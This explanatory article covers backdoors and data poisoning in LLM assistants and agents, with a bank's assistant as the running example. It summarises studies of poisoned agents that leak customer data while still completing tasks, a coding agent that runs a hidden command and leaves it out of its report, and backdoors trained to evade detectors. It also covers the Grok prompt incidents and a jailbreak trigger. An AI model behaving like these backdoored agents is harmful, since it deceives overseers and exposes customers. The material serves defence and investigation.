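A program can check every tool call, which raises *s* from 1% to 100%. If the backdoor makes the assistant send customer data to an outside server, a rule that holds back any message addressed to an unapproved destination would encounter ten triggered cases a day. It would have a 95% chance of encountering one within about seven hours, and it could also stop the data from leaving.

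Some actions are too common to hold every time. Suppose 20,000 requests a day lead the assistant to add a payee. If the backdoor adds fraudulent payees, the bank could spend its 10,000 daily reviews on these requests instead of on a random sample of all outputs. Reviewers would then see five triggered cases a day and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in about 14 hours, 50 times faster than with the same number of random reviews.

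The bank could write similar rules for deletions, changes to permissions and any access to an account other than the logged-in customer's. Ordinary code should enforce them, since a poisoned model might approve its own actions. These rules won't detect a backdoor that only makes the model give subtly bad advice, so the bank still needs people to read a random sample of replies.

### Agents that leak data and finish the job

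In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned two kinds of agent. One handled customer-service requests by calling tools, for example to look up an account or change an order. The other completed tasks in a web browser. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to send the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent on about 4,000 clean examples plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. With 40 poisoned examples, the agent never leaked data. With 80, it leaked data in 1% of triggered tasks, and with 100 (2.5% of the number of clean examples), in 97.1%. For the browsing agent, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and with 454, or 1% of its training data, it leaked data in 99.1% of tasks.

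Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter customer-service agent leaked data in 47% of tasks, while agents with 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters each did so in more than 99%.

Task success did not reveal the leaks because the agents sent out the data and then carried on with their work. In one example, a customer asks for help with the address on her orders. The agent looks up her account and sends her name, address, order numbers and some payment details to an outside server. It then changes an order and tells her that the $7.98 price difference has gone back to her PayPal account, and she thanks it and leaves.

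The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained only on clean data. In one experiment, a customer-service model completed 22.6% of its tasks before training and 43.8% after training on partly poisoned data. A developer who compared only these two figures would have had good reason to deploy it.

Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. After thousands of clean examples, the customer-service agents still leaked data more than 90% of the time, and the browsing agents did so every time.

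### Which defences noticed

Boisvert and colleagues tried several defences. Four guardrail models screened the training data for poisoned examples. A detector based on the model's weights looked for unusual internal activity during use, and three versions of GPT-5 judged the agent's actions. Each cell of the table gives the share of malicious cases that a defence caught, followed by the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flagged:

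| Defence | Customer service | Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails screening training data | 0–7.8%, 0.2–51.8% | 0.1–7.5%, 0.1–9.3% |
| Weight-based detector | 100%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5 nano as judge | 87.5%, 59.3% | 89.1%, 0% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0%, 89.2% | 100%, 0% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 23.1%, 34.3% | 29.1%, 0% |

The guardrail with the most false alarms flagged about half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card details. Screening worked better in another experiment, where the poison came from instructions hidden in the web pages where the developer collected examples. One guardrail caught 69.3% of those poisoned examples without a false alarm. But it would have missed more than 370 of the 1,242, and 225 had been enough to give the earlier backdoor some effect. Two lightweight guardrails that checked the agents during use did little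 to stop the leaks.

The weight-based detector, Watch the Weights, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights. It then measures how strongly the model's activity follows these directions on ordinary tasks and flags any task outside the normal range. It caught every malicious case, but only because it flagged almost everything. In customer service, the researchers set the normal range mostly with general tool-calling conversations, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. Setting the range with the agent's own work might help, but the detector also failed on browsing tasks, even though the researchers had calibrated it on the same collection of websites.

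The judges did much better on browsing than on customer service, probably because browsing tasks seldom require sending the user's goal to a server, whereas customer-service agents routinely handle personal data. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a defence has to consider the user's goal and the agent's earlier actions, since sending data is often legitimate.

A much simpler rule, blocking unapproved addresses, would have stopped every leak here, because the researchers counted a leak only when the data went to the attacker's address. But they point out that an attacker who can't reach an outside server might delete data, change permissions or email confidential information through an approved service. The bank therefore needs rules for those actions too.

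### Poisoned coding agents

Coding agents are a tempting target because they can run commands on a developer's computer. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead these agents to run an attacker's code. When an agent runs a command, the computer can record the new process, the files it changes and any network connection it opens. Defenders can use these records to check what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account.

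*Kerkoporta* (2026), another study from November, gives an example of why checking the agent's final reply isn't enough. A user asks a coding agent to find leftover to-do notes in some code. A tool returns a result containing the trigger, and the agent runs the attacker's command alongside the harmless search but mentions only the search in its final reply.

The extra command would still appear in a log of tool calls. The trigger came from a tool's result, so an investigator would need the results as well as the calls to reconstruct what happened. The agent's written reasoning also acknowledged the trigger and the command, and the researchers found that the backdoor didn't work without these acknowledgements. Other backdoors may not need them, so a company shouldn't rely on the reasoning alone.

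### Compare the request, the plan and the action

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that there are still few defences designed for backdoored agents. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, ReAgent, which uses two checks to look for contradictions between what the user asked, what the agent planned and what it did.

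During the task, ReAgent compares each action with the reasoning the agent wrote just before it. If the agent plans to look for a file and then deletes one, ReAgent raises an alarm. After the task, ReAgent prompts the model to infer the user's instruction from the reasoning alone, then compares the result with the real instruction. If the reasoning included a plan to delete files and the user asked only for a search, the two instructions won't match.

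Using both checks makes it harder for an attacker to hide a backdoor. The first should catch a bad action whose stated reasoning looks innocent, and the second should catch one that the reasoning openly plans. In one test with a database agent built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReAgent missed the malicious behaviour only 4% of the time, while the other defences missed it more than 90% of the time.

The experiments used older models and poisoned half of the training data, so they are weak evidence of how well ReAgent would detect a subtler backdoor in a current agent. ReAgent can also raise false alarms when it reconstructs the instruction imprecisely. Because the suspect model performs the checks, an attacker might train it to approve its own actions. The bank could have a different model make the comparison. It should also check consequential actions against rules before they happen, since ReAgent's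 second check comes too late to prevent a payment.

Monitoring can work well when an attack leaves an obvious trace. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied tools tampered with to hide pieces of an encrypted program in their results. Another component assembled and ran the program after the agents had finished. Their detector caught 99.5% of the successful attacks, typically with twelve steps left, and raised false alarms on about 1% of runs with no hidden pieces.

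However, it relied heavily on the length and randomness of the encrypted text. When the researchers removed those clues, it raised the alarm later and worked less well with unfamiliar tools. They also warn that a model backdoored through fine-tuning may leave no trace of this kind.

### Watch for unusually confident output

Some detectors monitor the model's token probabilities while it writes. ConfGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks for the fall in uncertainty that often follows a trigger. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step. If that probability exceeds 99% for more than ten tokens in a row, ConfGuard stops the reply and raises an alarm. A single token at or below 99% resets the count to zero.

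In an ordinary reply, the model's confidence drops regularly, whenever several words would fit. It drops less often when a backdoor produces a fixed sentence, because that sentence appears so often in training. For example, if training makes three passes over 10,000 examples, and 10% of them contain the attacker's sentence, the model processes each ordinary example three times and the attacker's sentence 3,000 times.

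Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of trigger and three sets of questions. In their main experiments, it caught an average of 94% to 99.8% of triggered replies, depending on the model and the questions. Average false-alarm rates ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. ConfGuard increased the average reply time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

The highest false-alarm rate in any single test was 60%, for a Qwen model answering commonsense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included similar questions, which made the model confident about ordinary answers too. A bank's assistant could set off false alarms in the same way whenever it repeats a standard legal notice. The bank would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own clean traffic, and perhaps exempt approved sentences. The test replies were at most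 50 tokens long, and longer replies give more opportunities for a false alarm.

All the backdoors in these tests produced a fixed piece of text: a sentence with a link, some web code or a command. Rachapudi and colleagues object that ConfGuard doesn't handle a trigger with several possible outputs, or misinformation that the model can express in many ways. The ten-token rule also misses very short outputs, because a poisoned judge that answers only "pass", or a poisoned guardrail that answers only "safe", can't produce a long enough run.

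ConfGuard can also miss a backdoor that the model has learned only weakly. On the commonsense questions, it detected few triggered replies when very little of the training data was poisoned, and close to 100% only when the poisoned share reached 15%. Agents are also difficult because, as Fernandez Arias and colleagues point out, their malicious behaviour may be spread over many harmless steps, which weakens any signal based on token probabilities.

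### Watch for a confident change of mind

Confidence alone can mislead, because a model is often rightly confident. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, look instead for a model that changes its answer without first becoming uncertain. They studied models that reason in writing about an image. When the image contains a trigger, such a model may begin correctly, then write something like "wait", as it would when correcting a real mistake, and switch to the attacker's answer.

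Their detector, InertiaGuard, pauses after each sentence of the reasoning and asks what the model would answer at that point. For each passage, it calculates

belief inertia = H − B

*H* is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of the tokens in the passage. *B* measures how much the answer changed. For each possible answer, the detector multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then adds up the results.

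Suppose a model looking at a road sign is 95% sure that it means "stop" and 5% sure that it means "go". After the next passage, it is 2% sure of "stop" and 98% sure of "go". *B* is then

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.95) = 2.84

If the model was uncertain about its wording and *H* was 6, the belief inertia is 3.16, which is consistent with a genuine correction. If it was almost certain and *H* was 1, the belief inertia is −1.84. InertiaGuard flags unusually low values, but only in passages that depend on the image. It tests for this by replacing the image with a black one and checking whether the token probabilities change. Fifty clean examples are enough to set the threshold.

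With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, InertiaGuard caught an average of 97.2% of hijacked answers on the two sets of questions used to train the backdoors, and 89.5% on two other sets. On the first two sets, a monitor that used only the entropy of the first token caught at least 73% of the hijacks from two of the attacks but no more than 9% from the other two, which is hardly better than chance.

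The researchers also trained backdoors to avoid InertiaGuard. The most successful one changed the answer gradually over several sentences, but InertiaGuard still caught 78% of its hijacks. Detection was weaker on open-ended questions, where there is no fixed list of answers to compare. InertiaGuard also needs access to the model's probabilities and the ability to rerun it on altered images, so a customer of a closed model usually couldn't use it.

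### Use the detectors to choose what people read

A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a system that blocks replies automatically. If ten out of 1 million daily requests contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day. Even if it caught all ten, only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

The detector could still help reviewers choose what to read. If they used their 10,000 daily reviews on a random fifth of the flagged replies, they would see about two triggered cases a day. They would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within a day and a half, compared with 30 days for a random sample of all replies. But if the backdoor's output is too short or too varied for the detector, nearly all of those reviews will be wasted, so the bank should keep some for replies that no detector has flagged.

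## Trace the change to its cause

Suppose reviewers find that the bank's assistant has recommended an unapproved payment service to several customers, and stored outputs show that it never did so in March. The bank now knows that the assistant's behavior has changed, but not why. Tirado thinks no true incident-response playbook exists for this situation yet, so the bank has to combine ordinary incident response with its own tests of the model.

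### Preserve the evidence

Restarting the system or installing the newest version, as many people would after a bad reply, could erase the settings, memory or temporary files that caused the reply. The bank should first send customers to a fallback, such as human staff, and keep the suspect system running where it can't reach real accounts. The bank should then copy the logs, full requests, verdicts, prompts and settings, along with any model files it holds, and record a hash of each copy. Nobody who could have made the change should be able to edit these copies.

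Investigating a hosted model is more urgent because the provider may replace it at any time. The bank should run its baseline tests against the endpoint the same day, save the complete answers, and ask the provider to keep its logs.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) puts collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity in the same stage of a response. The US agencies' voluntary practices cover highly capable agents that act without instructions from their operator or an attacker. A poisoned agent doesn't strictly fit that definition, but an investigator often can't tell at first which kind of incident has happened, and both kinds require the same records.

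### Fix the time of the change

The change happened between the last normal test and the first abnormal one. If the bank has approved 64 changes in that time and can rebuild each version, it can test the version in the middle to learn which half contains the cause. By repeating this on the remaining half, it can find a single responsible change in six tests. If the fault appears in only some replies, each test needs enough requests to show the fault reliably.

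The first bad reply may come long after the cause. A backdoor could have been in the model since the bank bought it, and the first customer to mention the trigger may have written only yesterday. To check this, the bank can send yesterday's request to the March version of the system. If that version also recommends the fraudulent service, the fault was already there in March and only the requests have changed.

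### List what changed and who could have changed it

The bank can now compare hashes and version numbers from before and after the change, including those of software packages and tools. It should also list the people and automated accounts that could have changed each component. Tirado would include anyone who can approve training data or connect one system to another. He thinks what an attacker could reach may matter more than whether the attacker was an outsider or an employee. If one account can edit both the judge's prompt and the test set, for example, the investigator should check everything that account has touched.

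An account that was active when the change was made is a lead but not proof, since dozens of people may have changed something that day.

### Swap components back one at a time

Next, the bank restores the old version of each changed component in turn, leaves everything else as it is now, and repeats the requests that failed. If the bad recommendations stop when it restores the old prompt, the new prompt is part of the cause.

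Besides restoring each old component in the new system, investigators should test each new component in the old system. Suppose the prompt and the model have both changed. If the fault needs both changes, restoring either old component stops it, and neither new component reproduces it in the old system. If either change is enough to cause the fault, restoring only one old component doesn't stop it, but each new component reproduces it in the old system. In this second case, an investigator who only restored components one at a time would wrongly clear both.

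With ten changed components, testing each one in both directions takes 20 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024. The bank can't restore the old model if the provider has withdrawn it. But if the fault remains after the bank has restored everything else, the cause is probably on the provider's side or in the requests.

### What each cause predicts

The remaining explanations predict different records and test results:

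| Cause | What the records should show | What the tests should show |
|---|---|---|
| Provider update | The bank's own files are the same; the provider may have announced a change | Behaviour shifts on one date, often on many topics |
| Edited prompt | The prompt is different, and somebody approved the edit | The old prompt brings back the old behaviour |
| Judge update | The judge's version or the full request it receives is different | The judge gives stored replies new verdicts |
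| Altered test set | The test file is different | The old test set gives the old pass rate |
| Shift in users' requests | Every component is the same | Live figures move, but fixed tests don't |
| Harmless fine-tuning | The model is different, and a training record explains why | The change follows the model and usually affects many topics slightly |
| Tampering | A file or setting is different, without a valid approval | The old file or setting brings back the old behaviour |
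| Poisoning | Possibly no difference since the baseline | The fault follows the model and appears mainly under one condition |

An approved edit and tampering can produce identical test results, so only the records of who made the change, and why, can separate them.

Distinguishing poisoning from harmless fine-tuning is harder. Both change the model, and ordinary training can also make it misbehave only under a narrow condition, as with the coding template that brought out harmful answers. A developer with the training data can remove the suspicious examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the developer knows that the examples caused it, but not whether anybody planted them.

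In a separate post on AI integrity, Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and it works only if nobody could have altered the stored data after training. The bank doesn't have its supplier's training data, so it would have to ask the supplier to run either test.

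### Grok's system prompt in 2025

In two well-documented cases involving the chatbot Grok, the cause lay outside the model. In May 2025, Grok's replies on X kept turning to "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement quoted by Neowin (2025) that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the part of the statement in IT-Online. Whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review, and xAI didn't disclose who it was.

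xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

On 8 July, Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. the night before had brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts and watching what happened, and identified three lines as responsible. One was an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. xAI said this made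 Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have refused.

Comparing the old and new prompts would have explained much of the May incident. The July incident was harder to trace because none of the three lines mentions Hitler or extremism, so a search for suspicious words could have missed them. The old instructions also came from other code. A company that hashes only its main prompt file could miss such a change, so it should hash the complete prompt that reaches the model.

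xAI described the July change as a faulty update, not sabotage. All of these details come from the company's own account.

### How likely is poisoning?

Suppose a component has one harmless change a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being poisoned. A monitor that detects both kinds of change equally well will detect about 1,000 harmless changes for every poisoning, so an alarm alone leaves the odds of poisoning at about 1 to 1,000. The rate of harmless changes is close to what Chauvin and colleagues measured for commercial endpoints, but the chance of poisoning is purely an assumption.

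Further evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if poisoned / chance of the finding if not poisoned)

If the odds of poisoning start at 1 to 1,000 and a finding is 200 times more likely with poisoning than without it, the odds become 200 to 1,000, or 1 to 5. The probability of poisoning is then 1/6, or about 17%.

Few findings are that strong. A shift in log probabilities barely raises the probability of poisoning, because harmless updates cause it too. Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47 backdoors (87%). If its false-positive rate were 5%, an alarm would be about 17 times as likely for a poisoned model as for a clean one, and the probability of poisoning would rise only to about 1.7%.

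A paired test could provide stronger evidence. Suppose the bank thinks its tests have a 40% chance of exposing a payment backdoor, and that only 0.2% of sound models would repeatedly recommend the same fraudulent service after one charity's name but not after similar names. That result would have a weight of 0.4 / 0.002, or 200. Training examples that pair the charity's name with the service could have even more weight. So could a running model whose hash doesn't match the released version, if nobody had approved a replacement. But the mismatch would show an unauthorised change, not necessarily a backdoor.

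The bank can multiply the weights of two findings only if they are independent. A scanner and a paired test that respond to the same odd token are partly the same evidence. The starting odds also matter a great deal:

| Yearly chance of poisoning | Finding with weight 20 | Weight 200 | Weight 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 67% | 95% |

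The bank doesn't need to be sure the assistant is poisoned before taking it offline. Tirado cites an IBM estimate that a breach through a supplier costs $4.91 million on average, though this covers all kinds of suppliers, not just AI. If taking the assistant offline during the investigation would cost $100,000, and leaving a poisoned one running would cost as much as IBM's average breach, it is worth taking offline whenever the probability of poisoning is above about 2%. The bank should have much stronger evidence before accusing a supplier of sabotage.

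### What MITRE ATLAS and NIST offer

An investigator can look for possible causes in ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE. Its techniques include poisoning training data and publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools. For each technique, the investigator can ask whether it could have reached the affected component and what traces it would have left. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

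ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) uses "feasible" for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. The grades can help an investigator decide what to check first, but they don't show how likely an attack is.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE used ATLAS to analyze real incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team matched the events to known techniques, diagrammed their order, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers relied on. The bank could draw a similar diagram for its assistant. But ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so it is little help in deciding whether a harmless update better explains the change.

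NIST's guidance covers AI risk management more broadly. Tirado directs his complaint about sign-up checks at one part of it, the AI Risk Management Framework. He acknowledges that the framework expects companies to have policies on their suppliers' software and data and to monitor both, but writes that "it's also where things end".

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends monitoring a system's behaviour in production, checking third-party resources regularly, and monitoring pre-trained models as part of routine maintenance. A company that checks its supplier only once, at sign-up, isn't following these recommendations.

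Tirado has a better case about practice. The framework is voluntary and describes outcomes, so companies still have to choose the tests and decide how large a change should worry them. NIST's companion guide, *Manage*, suggests that organisations document how they will deal with changes in accuracy, whether an adversary or something unrelated caused them. That is sensible, but a company still needs a way to tell which of the two caused a change.

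*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three NIST workshops with about 200 outside experts and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants described gaps in setting baselines and thresholds, and difficulty keeping logs across many connected systems. One said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

In June, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's work on incompleteness, to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft update to NIST's classification of attacks and defences. The update focuses on agents and is open for comments until 18 December. It should give investigators a common vocabulary, but they will still need a baseline to show that a particular component has changed.

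### How large is the risk?

Tirado thinks poisoning gets too much attention at many organisations. Most companies use models that others have built, so he would rather they asked whether their suppliers take the risk seriously. He makes an exception for companies that build agents, because one compromised part can pass its output to many others.

Banerjee is more worried and describes an accidental backdoor in Grok 4, whose training data from X was full of jailbreaks by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. A one-word prompt based on that pseudonym removed the model's safety limits. Banerjee knows of no evidence that the researcher intended this, but the case shows that public data can create a working backdoor in a commercial model. Investigators could therefore find a real trigger and matching training examples even when nobody had planned an attack.

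Banerjee concedes that the evidence for deliberate attacks through public data is mixed. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation. The researchers thought the chatbots had probably found the articles through web search, on topics with few reliable sources. Banerjee found no good evidence that the network had changed what models learned.

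Attackers compromised AI supply chains in 2026. Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* reports that a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM in March. Many companies use this package to connect their software to AI models, so it often holds their access keys for several providers. On 30 April, attackers put code that steals credentials into two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models. The security digest Last Week in AI reports that defenders detected and dealt with the attack within 42 minutes.

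Neither report describes a poisoned model. Both cases support Tirado's advice to look first at packages and at who has access. But they also support Banerjee's concern, since someone with stolen credentials might be able to alter training data or replace a model.

A small number of known poisonings is weak evidence that few have happened. If defenders notice only 5% of successful poisonings, the chance that they would miss all of 20 poisonings is 36%. But this is not evidence that any have happened. Companies therefore have to choose a starting probability with very little data, and that choice can matter more than their tests. In the table of probabilities, a finding with a weight of 200 raises a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to 2%, and one of 1 in 100 to 67%.

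For an ordinary company with a chatbot that only answers questions, Tirado's priorities seem right. A bank whose agent can move money has much more to lose, so it should investigate even when poisoning is less likely.

### Return to a known-good version

Once the bank knows the cause, the simplest repair is to restore a version from before the change. The bank should then check the restored files against their stored hashes, rerun the baseline tests, and repeat the requests that exposed the fault. As with known-bad tests, if 300 independent requests containing the trigger all get sound replies, the rate of bad replies to such requests is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

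Restoring a file leaves open the route that let someone change it, so the bank should also replace any stolen credentials, remove unnecessary access and then test the new controls. For example, an employee could try to edit a harmless line of the prompt without approval and check whether the system blocks the edit and raises an alarm.

After the July incident, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which checks it had actually put in place since May. The question was reasonable because the May controls addressed employees editing the prompt without review, while the July instructions arrived through a code update. The controls could have worked as intended and still not prevented the July incident.

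### Clean the model when no good version exists

If the poison was in the model from the start, there is no clean version to restore. The safest choice is usually a different model, preferably from an independent developer. If the bank can't replace the model, it can try to train the backdoor out, but ordinary safety training often fails, and training against a particular trigger requires knowing the trigger.

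*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a way around this problem. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

The experiments used an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its original backdoors responded to a place, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style, and made the agent do things such as delete files or transfer money. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In the rest, the original backdoor survived, weakened or was "rerouted", meaning its trigger now produced the second backdoor's action.

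The next step removed most of the remaining backdoors. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the known trigger and continue the user's task, the original backdoor's triggered rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to recognise the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The first approach lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

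Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. In models with two to four, planting another erased only 28 of 78 backdoors, or about 36%. Even when the researchers knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, 8 of the 60 other backdoors they checked remained above 5%.

Removing the harmful action also doesn't always remove the model's ability to recognise the trigger. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of one cleaned model that behaved normally. It isn't clear whether later training could reconnect the trigger to a harmful action.

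Two other studies suggest that success depends on how similar the backdoors are. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on chat models and greatly reduced how often triggers activated unknown backdoors. But the defender had to know the attacker's goal, such as making the model answer harmful requests.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) trained six models to ignore one of eight triggers at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the language to German also suppressed the one for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. Training on the same amount of clean text without triggers removed none of the backdoors.

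All three groups could measure their success because they had planted the "unknown" backdoors and could send the real triggers. The bank can't do this if it never found the trigger. It could plant several backdoors of its own, train against one and check whether the others disappear. If they survive, the cleaning was too narrow. Even if they disappear, the attacker's backdoor may work differently and survive. The extra backdoors may also make the model harder to clean.

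The bank should therefore give a cleaned model less access than one it has good reason to trust. The model could start by answering questions about opening hours, with no tools or customer data, while reviewers read a large sample of its replies. Before letting the model add payees again, the bank should repeat its paired tests and check that the rules outside the model still block unapproved payments.
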